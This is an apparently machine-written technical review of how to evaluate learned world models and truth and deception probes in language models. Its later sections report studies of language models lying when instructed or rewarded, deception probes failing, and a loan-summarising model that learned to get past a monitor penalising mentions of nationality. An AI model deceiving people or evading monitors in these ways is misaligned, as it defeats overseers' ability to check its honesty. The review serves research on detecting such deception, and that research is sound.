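We learn little about the simulators from the paddle and the score, because a linear probe predicts both just as well from the pixels. The ball seems more informative, but the baselines are too weak to show how much the simulators have added. Scores below −1 suggest that the baseline probes overfitted. Each linear probe was trained on about 8,000 frames, fewer than the 12,288 numbers in a single 64-by-64 colour frame. Zhang also used the same penalty on large weights for every linear probe. In Kutluozen and colleagues' experiments, doing this made an untrained network look much worse than it was.

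Most of what the probes found in IRIS comes from its encoder. The encoder's output already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer mainly predicts movement, which a probe for position in a single frame can't test.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations at one layer along the probes' directions and measured how much its predictions for Breakout changed. Larger pushes caused larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these directions. This is weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT, because Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and measured only the size of the change. A push along the direction for "ball further right" would have counted as a success even if it had made the paddle disappear.

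### Two conditions for a faithful simulator

Li and colleagues' definition of a world model doesn't cover actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, put them at the centre. Let f be the environment's true rule for getting from one state to the next, and let r(s) be the internal state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s. They call a simulator faithful if it meets two conditions:

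- Predicting a step gives the same result as taking the step and encoding what happened: f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.
- The encoding loses no information about the state: if s and s′ are different, so are r(s) and r(s′).

Suppose the vacuum cleaner is 2 metres from the west wall and is told to drive 1 metre east. The dynamics model can predict the new internal state from the old one, or the vacuum cleaner can drive there and the encoder can process the new camera frame. The first condition requires both methods to produce the same activations.

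To measure how nearly a simulator meets this condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency, or LRC. They encode the start of a recorded episode and run the dynamics model for H steps with the recorded actions, which gives ẑ_H. They also encode the real observations up to that point, which gives z_H. Then

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ(z_H − ẑ_H)² / Σ(z_H − mean z_H)²,

where the sums run over all episodes and all activations. This is R² with the encoded state in place of a label. A faithful simulator scores 100% for every H.

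The formula contains no fact about the environment. The simulator's own encoder supplies the answer that counts as correct, so a bad encoder can produce a good score. For example, an encoder might keep only the colour of the wallpaper, which differs between rooms but never changes during an episode. A dynamics model that copies its input would then score 100% without any information about where the robot is. Researchers call this kind of failure collapse. To detect it, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also train probes to recover each variable of the true state from z. Good probe scores support the second condition but can't prove it.

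*ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with decoders trained to infer which action led from one internal state to the next. This may be easy when the dynamics model produced the second state, because the action was one of the model's inputs and may have left a recognisable trace. The same decoder can fail when the encoder produced the second state from a real observation, where the action shows only through its consequences. Chen and colleagues therefore train decoders on one kind of transition and test them on the other.

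### Results on three control tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of simulator on three simple tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart (CartPole), and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 learns by reconstructing its observations and predicting rewards. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstructing anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own next encoding, and a separate planner later uses it to choose actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four copies of each on images and four on the true state variables, then tested them on 1,000 new episodes of random actions.

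Probes recovered positions well from nearly all the simulators, with 0% to 7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels. Velocity errors were larger, at 3% to 22%, and simulators trained on images did much worse than those trained on the true variables. A single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the encoder must estimate the speed from several frames. Without the speed, no dynamics model could predict the next position accurately.

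To see how much this mattered, they trained some image-based CartPole simulators with the true velocities as an extra input to the encoder. In testing, the encoder received these velocities only at the start of each rollout. LRC after ten steps rose from 30% to 81% for TD-MPC2 and from 97% to nearly 100% for LeWM, but fell from 64% to 38% for DreamerV3. They suggest that DreamerV3's dynamics model couldn't use velocities that only the encoder received.

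The table compares LRC with the reward that each simulator earned on CartPole:

| Simulator | Input | LRC, 10 steps (%) | LRC, 30 steps (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWM | True state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWM | One image and velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

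The last two rows show that high reward and accurate rollouts don't always go together. TD-MPC2's predictions were almost useless after 30 steps, yet it earned nearly as much reward as the version that received the true state. Its controller learned together with the dynamics model and gets a new observation at every step, so it may not need accurate long rollouts. LeWM predicted 30 steps well but still failed the task. Thirty steps last less than a second, which is shorter than the time needed to swing up the pole.

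The comparison isn't quite fair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from the same random policy as the test episodes, whereas the other two trained mainly on their own attempts at the task, so their training data may not have covered some of the test states. This gap can't explain all of the errors, because versions of DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 that received the true state scored over 95% at ten steps on the same test.

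According to the paper's abstract, none of the simulators solves its task by faithfully modelling the dynamics. That seems too strong for the LeWM that received the true state, which had an LRC of 99.9% and a high reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider are more careful in the discussion, where they present the results as counterexamples to the assumption that success implies an accurate model.

Another of their experiments shows that having all the information isn't enough to solve a task. They passed CartPole's true state through fixed, exactly reversible layers that scrambled the variables. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three.

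### When a probe can't see the fault

A probe on encoded states never uses the dynamics model, so it can't detect a fault in that model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider demonstrate this in CartPole without any learned components. The encoder is the identity, so the internal state is the list of true state variables. The dynamics model is the real simulator with random noise added at each step. A probe's R² is 1 at every noise level because the internal state already contains the variables it predicts. As the noise increases, LRC and the reward both fall.

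We can follow the arithmetic with the vacuum cleaner. Suppose its position along a corridor after any number of steps has a variance of 1 square metre across episodes. The dynamics model is exact except for an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres at each step. The variance of the accumulated error after H steps is 0.01 × H, so

LRC(H) = 1 − 0.01H.

This gives an LRC of 99% after one step, 70% after 30 and 0% after 100. If the error at each step is 20 centimetres, LRC is −20% after 30 steps. The probe's R² is 1 throughout. A swinging pole is even harder to simulate, because a small error in its angle can grow even if the simulator makes no further errors.

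The reverse experiment used exact dynamics and a noisy encoder. LRC collapsed, but probe scores stayed high, and the reward could stay high too. A simulator with a low LRC may therefore still be useful for planning.

One remedy is to apply the probe to predicted states as well as encoded ones. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) did this for a learned driving simulator. The probe detected whether an obstacle was ahead with an AUROC of 0.85 on encoded states. On predicted states, the AUROC fell to 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after 15. The car hit every obstacle unless it received the obstacles' coordinates from the driving program. Disagreement among the system's five dynamics predictors was supposed to signal uncertainty, but it identified rollouts with an obstacle no better than chance (AUROC 0.52).

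Kwon and colleagues conclude that the dynamics model loses the information, since they use the same probe throughout. However, they trained the probe only on encoded states, and it may be less accurate on predicted states that hold the same information in a different form. They argue that a fixed difference between encoded and predicted states would cause one drop at the first step and no further decline, but a difference that grew with each step could also produce a steady decline. They also had no labels for the predicted moments, and the obstacle's position relative to the car may have changed by then. They accept that retraining the probe on predicted states would be a better test. The study used only one trained simulator.

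### Similar probe scores and different success

A planner may be unable to use information that a probe can extract. Some planners run a rollout for each candidate plan and pick the plan whose final internal state is closest to that of a goal image. Suppose the internal state for a robot vacuum has two activations, its distance east of the goal and ten times its distance north of the goal, both in metres. A linear probe recovers both coordinates perfectly. A plan that ends 1 metre north of the goal has a distance of 10 in the internal state, and one that ends 5 metres east has a distance of 5. The planner picks the second plan, which leaves the robot five times as far from the goal as the first would.

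In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between probe scores and success in PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They trained versions of LeWM with and without extra training tasks, such as predicting which action connects two states. The probes predicted the environment's state, the action between two internal states and the action that leads towards a goal. The researchers also ran 64 random plans from each of 30 starting points, both in the environment and in the simulator, and calculated how well the simulator's ranking of the plans agreed with the environment's.

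| Version of LeWM | State R² | Action R² | Goal action R² | Agreement of rankings | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3 |
| With action prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0 |
| With four extra tasks | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3 |
| With action and goal-action prediction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7 |
| Standard, without protection against collapse | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

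Each probe's score varies by at most about 0.03 across the first four versions, while the success rate varies by 43 percentage points. The probes did detect the collapsed version in the last row, so they are useful for catching severe failures.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to how well distances in the internal state rank the plans. This can explain some of the improvement over standard LeWM, but not the difference between 64.0% and 92.7%, because those two versions ranked random plans about equally well. Near the end of a search, among the 30 best plans the planner had found, the agreement with the real ranking was close to zero for every version.

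Some of the gap could also be luck, since Wang and colleagues trained each version only once for this comparison. Each run made only one pass through the data. With ten passes, the best version succeeded 98.7% of the time, only 2.7 percentage points above the figure they list for standard LeWM. The probe results didn't reflect a difference that was large early in training and mostly disappeared later.

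### The same action in the real and the learned environment

A planner mainly needs to know what difference each action would make. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tests this by starting the environment and the learned simulator from the same state and giving both the same actions. The test has three stages:

1. A linear probe must recover the quantity of interest, such as a runner's speed, from encodings of real states.
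2. When different actions change this quantity in the environment, the same probe must detect the change from encodings of the real outcomes.
3. Only then does Vakalis apply the probe to the simulator's predicted outcomes and compare the predicted effects with the real ones.

If the first or second stage fails, a poor result at the third could be the probe's fault. Vakalis used two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a finger that spins an object, and reports these R² values for separately trained copies of each simulator:

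| Task and simulator | Current quantity | Real effects | Predicted effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWM (3 copies) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 copies) | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger, LeWM (3 copies) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

LeWM's predictions of how an action would change the cheetah's speed five steps later were worse than predicting no change. The predicted change in activations was nearly in the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 to the real change. The error was in the small part that encodes speed, where the predicted change was almost at right angles to the real one and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. If the real change has size 1, a prediction at right angles to it and twice as large has a squared error of 1² + 2² = 5, compared with 1 for predicting no change,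 which gives an R² of −4.

LRC could miss an error like this, because it adds up the errors in all activations and speed may account for little of their variance. The result doesn't hold in every case. PreJEPA's predicted effects were poor but not wildly wrong, and on the finger task one copy of LeWM failed badly while two did reasonably well. The cheetah result depends on a probe that barely detected the real effects, with an R² of at most 0.20.

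Vakalis also compared LeWM and TD-MPC2 on the cheetah with a simpler test, which scores predicted outcomes instead of the differences between them. LeWM's error was less than half of TD-MPC2's. A simulator can predict outcomes well but effects badly. If the vacuum cleaner is coasting at 30 centimetres per second and a command shifts it by 1 centimetre, a simulator that ignores the command still predicts its position accurately.

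The outcome test was also more informative about task performance than the error in predicting rewards. Across five sizes of TD-MPC2, the reward earned on the cheetah task tended to fall as the outcome error grew, with a rank correlation of −0.90, while the error in predicting rewards stayed small for all five. The largest model was among the best at predicting rewards, but it had the worst outcome error and did very badly at the task. This result is a warning sign, but five related models tested on one task are not enough to establish a general rule.

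### Changing the internal state once

Researchers can also edit a simulator's internal state and let the rollout continue. If the edit represents a change in the environment, later predictions should change to match. If only the next frame changes, the edit may have affected only the scene's appearance. The environment's program can compute exactly what should happen after the change. For example, *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) uses a world of two moving discs. The experimenter edits the simulator's state to change a disc's velocity, reruns the program with the changed velocity and compares the two paths.

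Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RolloutFaith*, tried to correct errors in predicted frames. They let each simulator predict four steps, edited its activations once during the next prediction and followed eight more predictions without further edits. An unedited rollout with the same actions and random noise served as the comparison. If q(h) is the quality of the prediction h steps after the edit, the two scores are averages over many tests of

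immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)

sustained gain = mean of [q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h)] for h = 1 to 8.

The strongest edit replaced the simulator's activations with those computed from the real observation. In one comparison, using the STORM simulator on the game CoinRun, this raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the edit and 61.3% without it. The average gains for STORM on CoinRun were much smaller, at 6.2 points immediately and 3.4 points over the following eight steps. The gain over those eight steps was positive for all nine combinations of three simulators and three tasks.

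This edit uses the correct answer, so it shows only that a useful correction is possible. Yao and colleagues also tested ten methods that compute the correction without being given it, including two based on probes. For DIAMOND on the game Crafter, using activations from the real observation gained 15.2 points immediately and 10.8 over the next eight steps, while working backwards from a probe to find the required change gained 0.9 and 0.2. The best of the ten methods beat the real activations in only one of the nine combinations. A probe that reads a property well may therefore be a poor guide to making a lasting change to it.

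### What each kind of agreement establishes

People also judge simulators that generate video by how realistic the video looks. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) argues that realism is an unreliable guide to whether a model has the right dynamics. It distinguishes errors of appearance, such as a blurred texture, from errors of dynamics, such as a glass that shatters before anything hits it. A video with errors of dynamics can still have sharp, convincing frames. The paper calls visual fidelity necessary but insufficient for a world model. "Necessary" seems too strong, since LeWM produces no pictures and can still predict CartPole almost perfectly from the true state.

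| Check | What a good result establishes | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State decoding | The internal state holds the property in a form the probe can extract | The dynamics model predicts the wrong consequences |
| Rollout agreement (LRC) | Predicted states match the encodings of what really happens | The encoder discards important variables |
| Matched actions | The simulator predicts how actions change a chosen quantity | Errors in quantities that nobody measured |
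| Task reward | The simulator and its controller succeed together | The controller compensates for bad predictions |
| Visual realism | The frames look like the environment | Objects move or interact wrongly |

State decoding and LRC complement each other because state decoding should detect a collapsed encoder that LRC can miss, and LRC can detect noisy dynamics that state decoding can miss. The PushT and cheetah results suggest that a simulator could pass both tests and still rank plans badly or mispredict a small but important effect.

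These checks also depend on which variables count as part of the state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's second condition treats any lost variable as a fault, but Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) designed their simulator, STARWM, to discard what it can't predict. In their test environment, actions control an object's colour, shape and size, while its position changes at random at every step. DreamerV3 encoded the position accurately, but probes could no longer recover the object's shape after 15 predicted steps. STARWM discarded most of the information about position and kept the other three properties almost perfectly. When the object instead followed a predictable path, STARWM also retained its position for 15 steps.

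## Probes for truth and deception

Researchers want probes for what a language model believes and intends, because a probe that could detect lying would help them check models whose answers look honest. But they have no record of a model's beliefs or intentions to check these probes against, as they do with an Atari game, whose program can give the true state at every step.

### Four labels for one statement

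Suppose a language model answers customers' questions for a maker of robot vacuum cleaners and writes, "The battery lasts two hours." A researcher could label this statement by whether it is true, whether the model believes it, whether somebody asked the model to say it, or whether the model means to mislead the customer. These labels can come apart:

| What happened | True | Believed | Requested | Meant to mislead |
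|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned the figure from an outdated manual | No | Yes | No | No |
| The company told the model to say "two hours", though the model has read that the battery lasts one | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| A user asked for a scene with a dishonest salesman, who says the line | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model knows that the battery lasts two hours only on a setting too weak for this customer's carpets | Literally | Yes | No | Yes |

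A stopwatch is enough to check whether the statement is true, and the prompt usually shows whether somebody asked for it. The other two labels depend on the model's internal state, which the probe was supposed to reveal.

### When a representation counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief:

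- Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the beliefs that the probe reads should mostly be true.
- Coherence: the beliefs should be roughly consistent with each other. If the model believes that Paris is in France, it should reject "Paris is not in France", and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result. The probe should also work on combinations of sentences joined by "and" or "or".
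- Uniformity: the same way of reading beliefs should work for every subject. A direction that means "true" for cities and "false" for numbers would fail.
- Use: the representation should guide what the model writes.

All four are matters of degree. The case for accuracy is that true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. A philosopher might ask instead whether the beliefs are reasonable given the training text, since we could train a model on lies. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that it is hard to work out which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on much of the internet.

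High accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because researchers can measure accuracy only on settled facts. On those facts, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe for either property would score well. Coherence is easier to test because researchers don't need to know the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't believe both that it is and that it isn't. However, coherence isn't enough either, because what most Westerners believe may also be fairly coherent, and so is the story in a well-plotted novel.

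Most studies of truth and deception probes report only how well the probes predict labels. Testing whether the model uses the information a probe detects requires an intervention. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, removed a truth probe's direction from Gemma-2-9B.

### High scores and negated sentences

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes that detected strategic deception in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999, according to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). They made their training examples by instructing a model to be either honest or deceptive and then inserting a true fact as its response. Each label recorded which instruction the model had received, so even the examples labelled deceptive contained no lies.

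If a model writes its own answers, the instruction can be a reasonable stand-in for lying. Let d_h be the share of answers that are lies under the honest instruction and d_d the share under the deceptive one, in situations where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie. With equal numbers of each, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on a share

½[(1 − d_h) + d_d]

of the examples. When Jayabahu tried five wordings of the instructions on Gemma-2-9B, the model lied 12% of the time under the honest ones and 85% under the deceptive ones, so the labels agreed on 86% of examples. A probe that detected only the instruction would therefore look like a good lie detector. The success of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes in new scenarios suggests that they detect something more general than the wording of an instruction. But the same researchers acknowledge that their probe partly responds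 to whether a scenario has to do with deception at all.

Probes for truth have a longer record of failing outside their training data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". Herrmann and Levinstein tested this method in earlier work. Accuracy on a collection of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with "not", even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

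Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that whether a truth probe generalizes to negated sentences depends heavily on the layer it is trained on. They trained linear probes on affirmative sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind. On negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they almost always ranked false sentences above true ones. Probes from the middle layers ranked the negated sentences correctly.

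An early layer might encode whether the city and country in a sentence belong together. In plain sentences, "belong together" and "true" are the same label, but in negated sentences they are opposites. For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true because Paris and Australia don't belong together. Similarly, if a probe for black discs in Othello is trained only on positions with black to move, "black" and "belongs to the player to move" are the same label.

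Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.10 respectively at layer 7 and about equal at layer 12, and by the middle layers the direction that doesn't reverse dominated. Bürger and colleagues (2024) had looked only at layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional space. Poulis and colleagues think this earlier study measured the model partway through computing the answer.

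Even in later layers, the probes didn't meet the criterion of uniformity. At layer 25, a probe trained on sentences about how many cities in a list of two are in a given country ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether those sentences were true. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer such questions correctly. If it often miscounts, its beliefs about the longer lists may be wrong, and even a perfect belief probe would not match the labels.

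### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers can't label statements whose truth they don't know, so Burns and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that needs almost no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It starts from pairs of texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher records the activations for both. To remove the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No", they rescale each of the two groups to have the same mean and spread. They then train a linear probe to give each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version, by minimising the sum over all questions of

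[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't distinguish "true" from "false", so the researcher still needs a few labels to determine whether a high output means "true" or "false".

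Burns and colleagues expected few features other than the model's knowledge to satisfy this loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reduce it to zero. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes both terms zero for every question.

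The proof doesn't show that a real probe would find such a feature. The activations might not encode the number of letters in a form that a linear probe can read, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that what a probe learns depends on details such as the prompt and the training procedure. So they tested the method on film reviews, using the language model Chinchilla-70B. With ordinary prompts, the method sorted the reviews into positive and negative fairly well. They then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The probes now predicted the tone of the review no better than chance, and many identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Those probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

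In a more realistic test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. The loss rewards any property that exactly one answer in each pair has, which includes agreeing with Alice as well as being correct. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where Alice had to repeat her opinion several times for an equally clear result.

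Farquhar and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods that look for the largest differences within the pairs and ignore consistency. They conclude that contrast-consistent search finds whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be knowledge. They expect more sophisticated methods to have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character in the text knows.

### One probe with two names

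Labels don't remove this problem if two candidate labels agree on every training example. In two 2026 studies, deception probes did worse than chance. Taufeeque and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.376 on unfamiliar material after further training of four models, and Natarajan and colleagues found 0.374 when prompts led a model to deceive. Jayabahu shows that a probe can score below chance even when the truth is easy to recover, so these low scores don't by themselves show that a model has learned to hide the truth or no longer represents it.

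In the demonstration game, the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial so that a probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter. For example, if the bit is 1 and "L" means 0 while "K" means 1, the model should answer "K" to an ally and "L" to a rival.

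On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on these trials to predict the bit produces exactly the same probe as training it to predict the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Ally trials alone therefore cannot show which of the two the probe measures.

On rival trials the bit and the prescribed answer are opposites. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.7 to two rival trials where the bit is 1, and 0.6 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. As a truth probe, it should score the first two higher, but it does so in only one of the four possible pairs, so its AUROC is 0.25. As a probe for the prescribed answer, it should score the other two higher, and it does so in three pairs out of four. In general,

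AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

This follows from the labels alone, whatever the model does, so a truth probe that scores near 0 predicts the prescribed answer very well.

Jayabahu also trained probes on a mixture of ally and rival trials to separate the labels. All the scores below are AUROCs for the secret bit on held-out rival trials, using the last layer. Some models learned to deceive through rewards, and others were only told to.

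| Model | False answers to rivals (%) | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100 | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80 | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 47 | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 54 | 0.969 | 1.000 |

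The last two models never learned the game and gave rivals one fixed answer, which was false about half the time because the bit was random. Their probes didn't reverse, although the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. Aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't determine which label a probe will follow.

A weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role can't compute the secret bit, for the same reason that a weighted sum of a disc's owner and the player to move can't compute the disc's colour in Othello. The probes trained on both kinds of trial must therefore have used some other information about the bit. This is good evidence that the deceptive models still represented the truth.

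The mixed probes had about 700 training examples instead of 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The mixture also included rival trials with correct labels, which wouldn't be available to someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Jayabahu kept no held-out scores for the mixed probes on ally trials, so we can't confirm that one probe works for both roles.

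The main limitation is that the prompt states the secret bit, so a probe may just be reading a copy of the prompt that survives in the activations. It could do so from layer 4 of the rewarded Gemma. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which a copy of the prompt can't easily explain. But no model deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it doesn't replicate the main result.

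The study also gives little evidence that the rewarded Gemma uses the direction the mixed probe found. Adding that direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

### Refitting the probe for each condition

Researchers often compare a model under several prompts, or at several stages of training, by fitting a new probe each time. A change in the score can then come from the model or from the probe. Jayabahu measured the difference by keeping Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed and giving it fifteen versions of an instruction to deceive rivals.

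One probe, fitted on ally trials under a reference wording, had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other fourteen wordings. New probes, each fitted on the ally trials of one wording, scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. On their own, these scores would suggest that some wordings make the model hide the truth. Under one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so a researcher could not have used ally trials to tell which probe to trust.

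Keeping one probe across conditions isn't always better than fitting a new one. Jayabahu took probes fitted on the game with a stated bit and applied them to a rewarded Gemma in the version with an inferred bit. Their AUROC fell to 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. A fixed probe fails if the model encodes the property differently in the new condition, and a new probe can detect a different property. Reporting both scores at least shows whether the choice of probe affects the result.

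### Alice and Bob

A better test of a truth probe would use questions whose answers the prompt doesn't give away. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built such a test by training models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In addition problems, Bob's rule is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 23 + 45, the model should accept 68 for Alice and 78 for Bob. The researchers made twelve sets of questions on subjects including arithmetic and science, and trained eight models on each, 96 in all.

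They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. As in the secret-bit game, a probe trained only on Alice could be learning either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, which differ for Bob. On questions where the characters disagree, an AUROC of 1 means the probe tracks the correct answer, and 0 means it tracks Bob's answer.

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated

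share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well a probe trained on Bob's answers predicts the truth, and the ceiling is how well a probe trained on the correct answers does with Alice. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of texts with opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between them. Trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%. In this harder test, the floor was an AUROC of 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the probe's AUROC was a little under 0.79.

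Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained the way its inventors intended, on all questions from both characters. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' explanation, because mixing characters introduces other prominent features.

Probes from the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those from later layers were less predictable. Similarly, in the models where the probes trained on ally trials in the secret-bit game reversed, those probes scored 1.000 at some earlier layer but failed near the final layer. One explanation is that these models first compute the correct answer and then convert it into the one they will give.

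The quirky models are a useful test because the researchers know both the correct answer and what the model should output, though they know less about what the model believes. Training changed the weights only slightly, so the correct answer may persist because the models already knew it and learned Bob's errors as a late adjustment. A model that learned its errors over a long period of training might work differently. The questions also use concepts familiar to people, so they don't test whether a probe could translate knowledge that fits no human concept.

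### Three problems with labelling deception

Bob's errors are false statements, but they aren't obviously deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematic attempts to achieve something by making someone else believe a falsehood. They describe three problems.

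One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A stick insect deceives predators without planning to. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden, either because it wants its owner to believe something or because whining has worked before. We could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when its owner is obviously sceptical. The same uncertainty arises with a model that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) trained to summarise loan applications. The model was rewarded for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned this or acquired a habit of criticising those applicants.

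Another problem is role play. One prompt in MASK, a popular test, tells a model that it is a secret agent who must reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a lie, but it also narrated its own posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly answered that they were implausible. Asked to guess who had written the prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher. The researchers admit that the question itself may have raised the suspicion. An actor who says false things on stage isn't lying to the audience, so it is unclear what a deception probe should report when a model may be playing a role.

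The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again under pressure and call the second answer a lie if it contradicts the first. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly. The instruction "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect as telling Gemini that it was Qwen, which counts against the explanation that it was only following instructions. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, its answer was false but honest.

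### Testing the proposed workarounds

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and doubt that any is sufficient. One is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone, but researchers still need to know what the model believes to label these statements.

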